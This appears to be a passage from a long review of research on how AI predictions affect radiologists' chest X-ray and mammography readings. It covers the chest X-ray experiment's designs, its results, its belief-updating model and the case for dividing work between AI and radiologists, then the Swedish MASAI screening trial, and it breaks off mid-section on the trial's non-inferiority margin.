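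Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The participating radiologists disagreed with the expert panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays did.

For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how probable she thought it was. Labels from "Highly unlikely" to "Highly likely" divided the slider into six ranges. Unless she had ruled the finding out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (of the heart or the space between the lungs).

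Some of the teleradiologists could also win a $120 bonus for accuracy. Their chance of winning fell as the average of (*p* − *y*)² rose, where *p* is the reported probability and *y* is the correct answer, 1 or 0. For a radiologist who believes the probability is *q*, the expected value of (*p* − *y*)² is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so she has the best chance of winning if she reports what she believes. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy. Radiologists who could win it moved somewhat further toward the AI's predictions, but a joint test of the bonus's effects was not statistically significant.

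### Three designs

The experiment combined three designs, because each way of comparing aided and unaided readings has a weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition, in random order |
| Washout | 33 | 60 | The same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| Second look | 35 | 50 | The same patients, always without AI first and then with it |

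In the no-repeats design, no radiologist reads the same case twice, which rules out any effect of memory. But the design cannot measure how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changes when the AI's prediction is shown.

The washout apparently worked, since radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

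In the second-look design, radiologists read each case unaided before seeing the AI prediction, so memory of the prediction cannot affect the unaided reading. The drawback is that they get a second chance to study each patient. This seems to matter little for the average results, because practice in the other two designs made radiologists faster but not detectably more accurate, and the average effect of AI on accuracy was much the same in all three designs.

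The experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect. *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024) describes a pilot with five radiologists in which AI predictions raised accuracy on airspace opacity by 1.5 percentage points. From this pilot, the researchers calculated that they needed at least 4,000 readings, and they collected about 21,000.

### The average effects

To separate the effects of AI and history, the researchers fitted this regression:

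*Y* = γ₀ + γ₁·AI + γ₂·CH + γ₃·(AI × CH) + ε

*Y* is the outcome of one reading, such as its error. AI is 1 if the radiologist saw the AI's predictions and 0 if not, and CH is the same for clinical history. The coefficients then have these meanings:

- γ₀ is the average outcome with the X-ray alone.
- γ₁ is the effect of access to AI when the history is hidden.
- γ₂ is the effect of history when the AI's predictions are hidden.
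- γ₃ is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of AI changes when the history is also on the screen.

The last term, ε, is everything else that makes one reading differ from another. If radiologists paid less attention to the history when they could see the AI's prediction, the history would reduce their error less than it does without the prediction, and γ₃ would be positive.

The two main outcomes are how far the radiologist's assessment is from the AI's prediction and how far it is from the reference standard, which is her error. The average for each condition in the table is a sum of the estimated coefficients.

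| Average distance | X-ray alone | With AI | With history | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI's prediction | 0.212 | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.173 |
| From the reference standard | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.217 | 0.221 |

Radiologists clearly used the AI, since access to its predictions reduced the gap between their assessments and the AI's by 18.3%. Access also seems to have affected their recommendations. In a separate analysis of the same data, *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel compared readings with both AI and history against readings with history alone. Access to the AI raised the odds that radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up by 56% when the AI's confidence was above the median, and lowered them by 12% when it was below.

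Access to AI did not make radiologists more accurate. Their average error rose by an estimated 0.003, with a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.011. The experiment therefore rules out a reduction in average error of more than about 2% by this measure. AI also made readings about 4% slower.

Clinical history reduced the error by 4.0%. The gain is small, but it suggests that radiologists can get information from the record that they cannot get from the image.

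The estimated interaction is close to zero, at 0.001, but its interval runs from about −0.009 to 0.011. Since the effect of history is only 0.009, the data are compatible with AI either doubling the benefit of history or eliminating it. The experiment is large enough to show that AI has little effect on average error, but too small to show whether radiologists use the history less well when they have AI.

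The lack of improvement is surprising because the AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided report could reach an AUC of 0.88, so there was room for a modest improvement. The AI did better than 69% of radiologists on each of the two main findings, but better than only 43% on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

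### When the AI is unsure

The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 0.2, radiologists who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who did not. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, those who saw it were less accurate and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few patients had predictions above 0.8 to learn much about confident positive predictions.

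One reason for the losses is that AI predictions between 0.2 and 0.6 led radiologists to report higher probabilities than they otherwise would have. The panel counted the two findings as present in only about 15% of cases, so raising the probability usually made the radiologists' estimates less accurate.

The AI's predicted probabilities may have been too high. In the no-repeats design they averaged about 0.31, roughly twice the rate at which the panel found these conditions, assuming the average covers the same two findings, as seems likely. A model can have a high AUC and still give inflated probabilities, because AUC measures only how well it ranks patients. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the same radiologists and found that AI helped them more when its prediction was too low than when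 it was too high by the same amount.

The researchers measured error as the absolute distance between the reported probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent), which could also exaggerate the harm. Suppose the true chance of a finding is 0.3. A radiologist who reports 0.1 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the AI leads her to report the true chance, 0.3, her expected error rises to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Radiologists can therefore have larger measured errors when they report their uncertainty accurately, and an uncertain AI prediction is likely to make them more uncertain.

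The rise in wrong follow-up decisions only partly answers this, because a cautious radiologist may reasonably follow up a finding that she thinks is probably absent. A better answer comes from a simulation in which the researchers estimated what an ideal reader would report after correctly combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own information. Scored by the same absolute distance, this ideal reader improved with access to AI, including where the real radiologists got worse.

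Agarwal and colleagues argue that this shows radiologists don't combine evidence correctly, since a reader who did could ignore unhelpful information and so should not do worse on average when given more. They attribute the losses to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of what they saw in the same X-ray. They leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand what the AI's numbers mean.

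The researchers also sorted cases by what the radiologist had reported without AI. Access to AI seemed to help when the radiologist had been uncertain and to do harm when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. This result suggests a simple rule for when to show the AI's prediction, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### What chance does to a second reading

No radiologist gives the same probability every time she reads the same X-ray. For a healthy patient's X-ray, one radiologist might report a 0.1 probability of disease half the time and 0.5 the other half, by chance. If she ignores the AI, her average error is 0.3 with or without it.

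If we sort her cases by her unaided report, her reports with AI will average 0.3 both where she happened to report 0.1 and where she happened to report 0.5. The AI therefore seems to have increased her error by 0.2 in the first group and reduced it by 0.2 in the second. It appears to harm her when she is confident and help her when she is uncertain, even though it has had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A reading that is unusually good or bad partly by chance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

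Sorting by the AI's prediction does not create this illusion, because the prediction does not depend on the radiologist's reading. The imaginary radiologist has an average error of 0.3 in both conditions, whatever the AI predicted.

In their appendix, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the sorting by unaided report for each design separately, with other reference standards, and after correcting the radiologists' probabilities for over- or underconfidence. None of these checks solves the problem, because the same report still both sorts the cases and serves as the baseline for measuring the change. The researchers use other radiologists' readings to correct for this kind of noise, but only in their model of how radiologists update their beliefs.

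The experiment's data would allow a cleaner test. In the washout design, each radiologist read every patient's X-ray twice without AI, once with the clinical history and once without it. Researchers could sort the cases by the radiologist's report on the X-ray alone, then compare the same radiologist's two readings with history, one with AI and one without. Chance variation in the report used for sorting would then no longer affect the comparison. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the pattern by radiologists' confidence is real. This problem does not affect the finding of losses from uncertain AI predictions.

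### Whose opinion counts as correct

The reference standard is also open to question because it is based on expert opinion rather than confirmed disease. The five experts, from Mount Sinai Hospital, had both the X-ray and the clinical history, so they had information the AI lacked.

The researchers tried several other standards. Two of them replace the Mount Sinai panel with the other radiologists in the experiment, using only readings made without AI. These peer standards agree with the panel on about 89% of cases, but using them changes some of the results.

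| Reference standard | Share of radiologists the AI outperforms | Effect of AI on error | Effect of history on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 0.5 (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel average above 0.3 | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Panel average, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Panel average used as a probability | not reported | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Peers who saw the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
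| Peers who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

Negative numbers are improvements, and most of the estimates have a standard error of about 0.004. The AI did better than most radiologists when judged against the panel, but this result depends heavily on that choice of standard. When the standard was the assessments of their peers, more than half of the radiologists did better than the AI. A peer standard probably favours the radiologists, since colleagues with similar habits make similar mistakes. But the panel has habits too, and the data don't show which group is closer to the truth.

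The finding that AI gives no large average gain holds up better. The most favourable standard shows an improvement of 0.006, or about 3% of the error. It compares radiologists' answers directly with the panel's average, so a radiologist who reports 0.4 when the average is 0.4 has no error. The least favourable standard comes from peers who saw only the X-ray. It makes AI look harmful partly because those peers judged without AI, so radiologists who follow the AI move away from the standard.

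The benefit of history is harder to interpret, because it appears only when the standard comes from experts or peers who saw the history. History may help radiologists find what is really there, in which case a standard made without it would not reflect the improvement. But a note about suspected pneumonia might also make everyone who reads it more inclined to see pneumonia, which would increase agreement between radiologists and experts even when they are all wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require a standard that does not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. When the researchers kept only cases on which the panel was clear, the estimated benefit fell to 0.004, which chance could explain.

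### Who gains from access to AI

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists in the experiment were more accurate with AI. If AI had no effect on anyone, about half would still improve by chance, so this result does not show that AI helps half of all radiologists and harms the rest.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate real differences from chance by pulling each radiologist's estimated gain toward the group average. The adjusted gains still ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale across 15 findings. The radiologists' unaided errors were between about 6 and 14 points, so the change was considerable for some of them.

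Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit, even in combination. When a model used these traits to predict gains, radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points and those with lower predicted gains improved by 0.09.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict the gain either, although a careless analysis would have suggested that it did. The problem is again regression to the mean, this time among radiologists instead of cases. A radiologist who has bad luck on her unaided readings will seem less skilled than she is, and will also seem to improve with AI. Yu and colleagues show that a regression of the gain on unaided error then estimates the slope as

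slope = [Cov(true gain, true error) + *V*] / [Var(true error) + *V*]

where *V* is the variance that chance adds to the measured unaided error. If the true gain has nothing to do with skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive because of the *V* on top.

When the researchers measured skill and gain on the same cases, they found a highly significant slope of 0.31. They then measured gain on one case at a time and skill on all the others, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant. All four researchers who ran the original experiment co-wrote this analysis, so it is surprising that they did not make a similar correction when they sorted cases by unaided report.

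The AI's accuracy on a case predicted how much radiologists gained from seeing its prediction. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, access reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was true of only 371 of more than 175,000 readings, access increased their error by 16.8 points. Yu and colleagues caution that the cases the AI gets wrong may differ in other ways, so its error may not be the only cause.

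Martin reached a more hopeful conclusion in November 2026, using data on all 227 radiologists from Collab-CXR, the experiment's public dataset. Martin found that radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. These figures are much higher than the 73% of decisions that Agarwal and colleagues report as correct in the same experiment.

The difference is partly due to what each analysis counts as an answer. The 73% is the share of decisions about treatment or follow-up that matched the panel. Radiologists recommended follow-up for 31% of the findings, about twice as many as the panel counted as present, so many decisions were scored as incorrect just because the radiologists were cautious. Martin ignores these recommendations and counts a radiologist as calling a finding present if she put its probability above 0.5. By that rule, radiologists with the history and without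 AI were right about 81% of the time on the two main findings.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of findings. Martin includes all 15 that have AI predictions, most of which are rare. When Agarwal and colleagues pool a similar set, the panel counts only 4.3% of the findings as present, and radiologists are right about 91% of the time. Calling every finding in that set absent would be right almost 96% of the time. The 90% is therefore not evidence of great skill, and many of the errors behind it must be false alarms.

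Martin related each radiologist's gain from AI to two traits, ability and calibration, and measured both on cases other than the one used for the unaided baseline. Ability is the share of unaided answers that were right. Calibration is how close a radiologist's average confidence is to that share. Someone who is 97% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of seven points. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. With 15 findings per patient, a difference of 0.69 points is about one more correct answer for every ten patients.

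This result conflicts with Yu and colleagues' less than it seems to. Without calibration in the model, the relationship between ability and gain was about half as strong and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Yu and colleagues' estimate was in the same direction, but it came from a smaller sample and used a different measure of error.

The result for ability is more convincing than the result for calibration because its estimate has the same sign and a similar size in all three designs. The estimate for calibration is only 0.15 in the washout design, where chance could easily explain it, and 0.81 in the second-look design. In the second-look design, radiologists saw AI predictions only when they read an X-ray again, so well-calibrated radiologists may just be better at correcting themselves on a second reading. Martin also did not register the analysis in advance, and a different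 measure of calibration gave a weaker result that was not statistically significant.

For now, a hospital cannot use a radiologist's CV to decide whether she should have AI. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response on a set of cases that resembles the hospital's own patients. Such a test would need more cases than most radiologists read in this experiment, which was 30 patients with AI and 30 without. With so few readings, chance variation can easily look like a real effect.

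## How radiologists weigh AI predictions, and the case for dividing the work

Agarwal and colleagues model how radiologists combine AI predictions with what they already know, to explain why radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions. They conclude that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions with their own knowledge better.

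### Why more information should not hurt

An ideal Bayesian reader starts with correct probabilities and revises them by exactly the amount that new evidence warrants. More information cannot hurt her on average, because she changes her decision only when the change lowers her expected loss.

Suppose a missed finding is twice as bad as a needless follow-up, which is about the ratio that Agarwal and colleagues infer from the median radiologist's own recommendations. The ideal reader then follows up any finding with a probability above one in three. If a patient's probability is 30%, the reader does not follow up, and her expected loss is 0.30 missed findings. Suppose the AI's output then splits such patients into two equal groups, with probabilities of 10% and 50%. She does not follow up the first group, and her expected loss there is 0.10 per patient. She follows up the second group, where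 half of the follow-ups are needless and each needless one counts as half a missed finding, so her expected loss is 0.25 per patient. Her average loss falls from 0.30 to 0.175. If the two groups' probabilities had been 28% and 32%, she would have followed up neither, and her average loss would have stayed at 0.30.

Some individual patients still do worse, such as the healthy ones in the 50% group. But real radiologists did worse on average across all the cases with uncertain predictions, which an ideal reader should not do. People may look less carefully when an answer is already on the screen, and so gather less information of their own, though the radiologists took slightly longer with AI, which makes this less likely. Agarwal and colleagues look for the explanation in how radiologists revise their probabilities.

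### Two weights and an overlap

The model uses odds, because evidence combines more simply in odds than in probabilities. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. To update on new evidence, an ideal reader multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Agarwal and colleagues adapt an equation that the economist David Grether used to study how people revise beliefs:

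log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* × LLR + *d* × log[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

*q* is the probability of the finding given the reader's own information, and *p* is the probability she reports after seeing the AI's prediction. LLR is the log-likelihood ratio of that prediction. It is positive if the prediction supports the finding, negative if it counts against it, and zero if it adds nothing. The weights *b* and *d* measure how strongly she responds to the AI and to her own information, respectively. For an ideal reader, both weights equal 1, and she calculates the LLR given everything she has already seen.

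The model allows for three kinds of mistake:

- Automation bias means that *b* is greater than *d*, so she gives the AI more weight than her own information.
- Automation neglect means that *b* is less than *d*, so she gives the AI less weight than her own information.
- Signal dependence neglect means that she uses the LLR that would be correct if the AI's prediction and her own reading were independent evidence, although both come from the same X-ray.

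The third mistake can shift a radiologist's confidence in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and the AI gives a probability of 0.5 for airspace opacity. That is high compared with its predictions for all X-rays, so on its own it counts in favour of the finding. But if the AI usually gives 0.7 to X-rays with a patch like this one, 0.5 is low, and a radiologist who has already seen the patch should become less confident. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of what they saw will become more confident instead.

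### Why neglect alone does no harm

A reader who only underweights the AI, with *d* equal to 1, revises her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose she again puts a patient's probability at 30% and follows up when it is above one in three. If the AI prediction justifies 54%, a reader with *b* = 0.26 raises her estimate only to 36%, but she still follows up, as the ideal reader would. If the prediction justifies only 39%, she raises it to 32% and does not follow up. She misses a chance to improve, but makes the same decision she would have made without AI. Whenever her underweighted revision is large enough to change her decision, the full revision would have changed it too. So automation neglect alone wastes information but never makes a decision worse, judged by the best probability available at the time.

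A reader with automation bias lacks this protection because they can overshoot. If the prediction justifies raising the estimate from 30% to only 32%, a reader with *b* = 2 raises it to 34% and orders a follow-up that the ideal reader would not.

Ignoring dependence can be worse still. Suppose the reader at 30% sees a prediction whose LLR is 2 if she treats it as independent, but −0.3 given what she has already seen. Her log-odds start at −0.85 and should fall to −0.85 − 0.3 = −1.15, a probability of about 24%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimate, *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, they instead rise to 0.26 × 2 − 0.88 × 0.85 = −0.23, or about 44%. She becomes more worried when she should have become less so, and orders a follow-up.

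| Reader who starts at 30% | *b* | *d* | LLR used | Reports | Follows up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 24% | No |
| Only underweights the AI | 0.26 | 1 | −0.3 | 28% | No |
| Only ignores dependence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 76% | Yes |
| Estimated radiologist | 0.26 | 0.88 | 2 | 44% | Yes |

In this example, underweighting the AI limits the error from ignoring dependence. If a hospital persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI more without teaching her about the overlap, her report would rise from 44% toward 76%, even further from the correct answer. A radiologist can also give the AI less weight than her own information and still make an error because of it, so the harm from wrong advice in the earlier experiments is compatible with automation neglect as this model defines it.

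The guarantee that neglect does no harm holds only when *d* is exactly 1. With *d* = 0.88, a reader who starts at 10% and sees an uninformative prediction reports 13%, because a weight below 1 pulls every probability toward 50%. Agarwal and colleagues consider 0.88 close enough to 1 for the theory to be a useful guide, but some of the harm could come from the pull toward 50%, since radiologists usually start from low probabilities.

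### Estimating the weights

Estimating *b* and *d* requires the same radiologist's reports on the same patient with and without AI. Only the washout and second-look designs provide such pairs, so the estimates come from 68 of the 227 radiologists and 11,420 pairs of readings on the two main findings. In each pair, *q* is the probability reported without AI and *p* is the probability reported with it. The researchers treat reports below 5% as 5% and those above 95% as 95%, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.

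The LLR is harder to obtain because nobody can observe everything a radiologist noticed in an X-ray. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the expert panel's answer from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided reports. The change in log-odds from her unaided report to this combined prediction is the LLR that an ideal reader would use. For a reader who ignores dependence, they calculated how far the AI's prediction alone moves the log-odds from the level implied by the finding's overall frequency.

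To keep chance variation in radiologists' reports from distorting the weights, the researchers used the part of each term that they could predict from other radiologists' readings of the same patient.

This method assumes that once the researchers know a radiologist's unaided reports and whether the finding is present, anything else she knows is unrelated to the AI's prediction. This could fail. For example, one radiologist may report 30% because she sees a faint patch, and another because the lungs look clear but the patient has a fever. The same AI prediction should change their estimates by different amounts. The researchers reduce the problem by including each radiologist's reports on all the other findings, and by training separate models for readings with and without the clinical history. They cannot rule it out, because two radiologists could give the same reports on every finding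 for different reasons.

They then compared three models of the radiologist. The J-statistic in the table measures how badly each model fits the data, so lower is better.

| What the radiologist takes into account | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as independent, one finding at a time | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for overlap with her own reading of that finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
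| Also allows for overlap across the other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first model fits best by a wide margin, and statistical tests reject the other two (*p* < 0.001). Only the first model reproduces the losses from uncertain predictions. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This contradicts a simpler explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

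The evidence for dependence neglect seems stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. All three models give *b* below *d*, but they use the radiologists' unaided reports without correcting for over- or underconfidence. When the researchers made that correction first, the model that ignores dependence still fitted best, but its weights became *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64. By that estimate, radiologists give the AI almost as much weight as their own information, and too little weight to both. The researchers did not preregister this model comparison.

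As a further test, they sorted the readings by comparing the two versions of the LLR. In 22.5% of readings, the two have opposite signs, so a radiologist who ignores dependence updates in the wrong direction. In another 25.1%, she updates in the right direction and no further than she should, even at full weight. In the remaining 52.4%, she updates in the right direction but may go too far.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change in the best-fitting model | Change for an ideal reader |
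|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.085 |

Radiologists did get worse on the readings where the best-fitting model predicts they would move the wrong way, while an ideal reader would have improved considerably. But the model explains the size of the changes poorly. Weighted by share of readings, the middle group, where the model predicts almost no harm, added about 0.017 to the average error, while the wrong-direction group added about 0.009. A reading's group depends partly on the unaided report, so chance variation in that report may distort these figures, as it may have distorted the comparison by radiologists' confidence.

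### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues consider three ways to decide a case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI runs first on every X-ray, and its prediction determines which of the three to use. For each prediction, they choose the option with the lowest value of

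*m* × *V* + *C*

*V* is the expected loss from wrong decisions, counted in missed diagnoses. A needless follow-up counts as a fraction of a missed diagnosis. *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. They set it at $10 per patient, about what they paid for a reading, and at zero for the AI. The last term, *m*, is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. Nobody knows this figure, so they repeat the calculation for a wide range of values.

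The value of *m* determines how much accuracy a radiologist must add to justify her fee. If she would reduce the expected loss on a type of case by 0.02 missed diagnoses (an invented figure), paying her $10 makes sense only if a missed diagnosis costs more than $500.

For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists take more cases, most of them without AI, until their share levels off at 51%. The AI still decides the other 49%, however high the cost, because it made better decisions than the radiologists on those cases. Once their share levels off, dividing the cases this way saves an average of $4.90 per case in radiologists' time and leads to better decisions than radiologists make alone.

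There is little room for radiologists and AI to work together on a case, because AI predictions help radiologists mostly on cases where the radiologists are not needed. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, seeing its prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do better without its prediction than with it. Ideal readers, by contrast, would work with the AI on a rapidly growing share of cases as the cost of a missed diagnosis rose above $100. Even at $10,000, 21% of cases would go to the AI alone, because an ideal reader would make the same decision and charge $10.

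This allocation uses the measured results directly, so it would stand even if the belief-updating model were wrong.

The allocation's weakest point is that it treats one finding at a time. If the AI decides about airspace opacity but a radiologist must still open the image to look for a broken rib, the hospital saves nothing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits cases in which the referring doctor asks about one particular finding.

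The allocation also treats the expert panel's opinion as the truth. The AI did much worse against the standard set by the radiologists' peers, so it would probably receive fewer cases under that standard. Dividing the work also faces a legal obstacle, since most of the AI tools that the FDA has approved for clinical decisions support a doctor rather than decide alone.

In a commentary in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol urged radiologists to consider a "division of labor" with AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*.

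### Could radiologists learn to do better?

Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the work only if radiologists' mistakes cannot be corrected, and their experiment did not test ways of correcting them. The radiologists studied 50 sample predictions before they started, and these may be far too few to learn how the AI's output relates to what they see themselves. Months of use, with feedback on which readings were correct, might teach them more. The model suggests that such training should concentrate on the overlap, for example by showing what the AI usually predicts for X-rays that look alike.

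Another possibility is to change when the prediction appears. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and compared showing the AI's output from the start with showing it only after a provisional decision. They suggest that AI output may help most when it disrupts the reader's thinking least. In the chest X-ray experiment, the average effect of AI on accuracy was similar whether the prediction was there from the start or came after an unaided reading, which gives little reason to expect much from changing the order alone. However, different radiologists took part in those designs, so differences between them may have affected the comparison.

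If the radiologist first records a provisional probability, software can also combine it with the AI's prediction, so she does not have to weigh the two herself. In the chest X-ray data, an ideal combination was somewhat more accurate than the AI alone. But a radiologist who knows that a formula will dilute her opinion may exaggerate it, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

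### What happens once cases are sorted

The calculation of who should read which cases assumes that radiologists will read their assigned cases just as they did in the experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) question this assumption in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using a fact-checking experiment. They asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave for each statement. They then tested five ways of dividing the work in an experiment with another 2,000 people.

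In one calculation, the AI accepts as true every statement to which it gives a probability above 58%, and people judge the rest without seeing its predictions. If people judged these remaining statements as they did when they saw the full set, they would be right 61.2% of the time. But the remaining statements are less likely to be true than the full set, and people who know this should become more sceptical. Allowing for that response raises the predicted accuracy to 65.3%. The researchers did not test this arrangement, so the four-point difference is a prediction.

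The same could happen in radiology. If the AI removes the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, the remaining patients are more likely to be ill. A radiologist who knows how the hospital sorts its cases can infer this when an X-ray reaches her, so she is no longer working entirely without AI. This might make her more accurate or lead her to raise too many false alarms. The chest X-ray experiment cannot show which, because its radiologists read unsorted X-rays.

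Among the arrangements the researchers tested, dividing the work did well. When the AI judged the statements on which its confidence was high and people judged the rest, accuracy was 74.9% if people saw the AI's probability for those remaining statements and 74.7% if they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI alone was 73.3% accurate. People who judged every statement were 72.3% accurate with the AI's help and 68.9% accurate without it, so showing the AI's output was clearly worthwhile in this task where a human must make every decision.

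The fact-checkers also gave the AI less weight than their own information, but apparently for a different reason. In the same log-odds model, their weights were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own information, so they mainly erred by trusting themselves too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs do the reverse. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, but their accuracy barely improved with practice. This makes it seem slightly less likely that feedback will solve the problem, although 30 or 40 statements are few compared with the number of cases a radiologist reads in a year.

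The best division of work also depends on how good the AI is. With GPT-4o, the best division leaves 45.5% of statements to people and is predicted to beat the AI alone by 2.3 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web access, people would still judge 13.9% of statements but would add only 0.4 points. The shares calculated for chest X-rays are likewise specific to CheXpert, a 2019 model, and a hospital with a newer model would have to recalculate them.

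## The view that access to AI improves care: trials in mammography and chest radiography

Some breast screening programmes already divide the reading between radiologists and AI, and researchers there have measured what happens to the women screened. Many of these researchers view AI more favourably than the reader studies suggest. They judge AI by how many cancers the whole service finds and misses when using it, even though a radiologist will sometimes follow the software into a mistake. On this view, missing a few cancers because of a misleading score may be acceptable if the service also finds many that it used to miss.

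Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that they designed the Swedish MASAI trial to introduce a "beneficial bias" in radiologists. Knowing that an examination has a low AI score should lead them to raise fewer false alarms, and knowing that it has a high score should lead them to miss fewer cancers. The same tendency to be swayed by AI made readers miss cancers in Taib's experiment, but in a screening programme the reassurance of a low score is usually justified.

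### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Of these, 172 opted out of the trial, and the other 105,934 were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. In the AI group, the program gave about 7% of examinations a score of 10, so a second radiologist still read them. It also flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the program's finding was an obvious false positive.

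Hernström and colleagues reported the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| Result in MASAI | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
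| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). It added few false alarms, since 83 extra recalls came with 76 extra cancers. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, though this would overstate the time saved if each reading took longer with AI.

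The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whom the program had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that a human should keep the final decision, since recalling everyone with a high score would have produced far more false alarms.

Detecting more cancers can lead to overdiagnosis, which is finding and treating cancers that grow so slowly they would never have harmed the woman. The risk is greatest for in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, but the number of low-grade ones, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not rise.

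The gain seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The published rates imply roughly 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the last 26,000 women, a much wider gap. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it more, but with so few cancers, chance could account for the change.

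### Why "non-inferior" does not mean better

MASAI tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior on the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be before they call it unacceptable. The MASAI team set this margin at 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.20.

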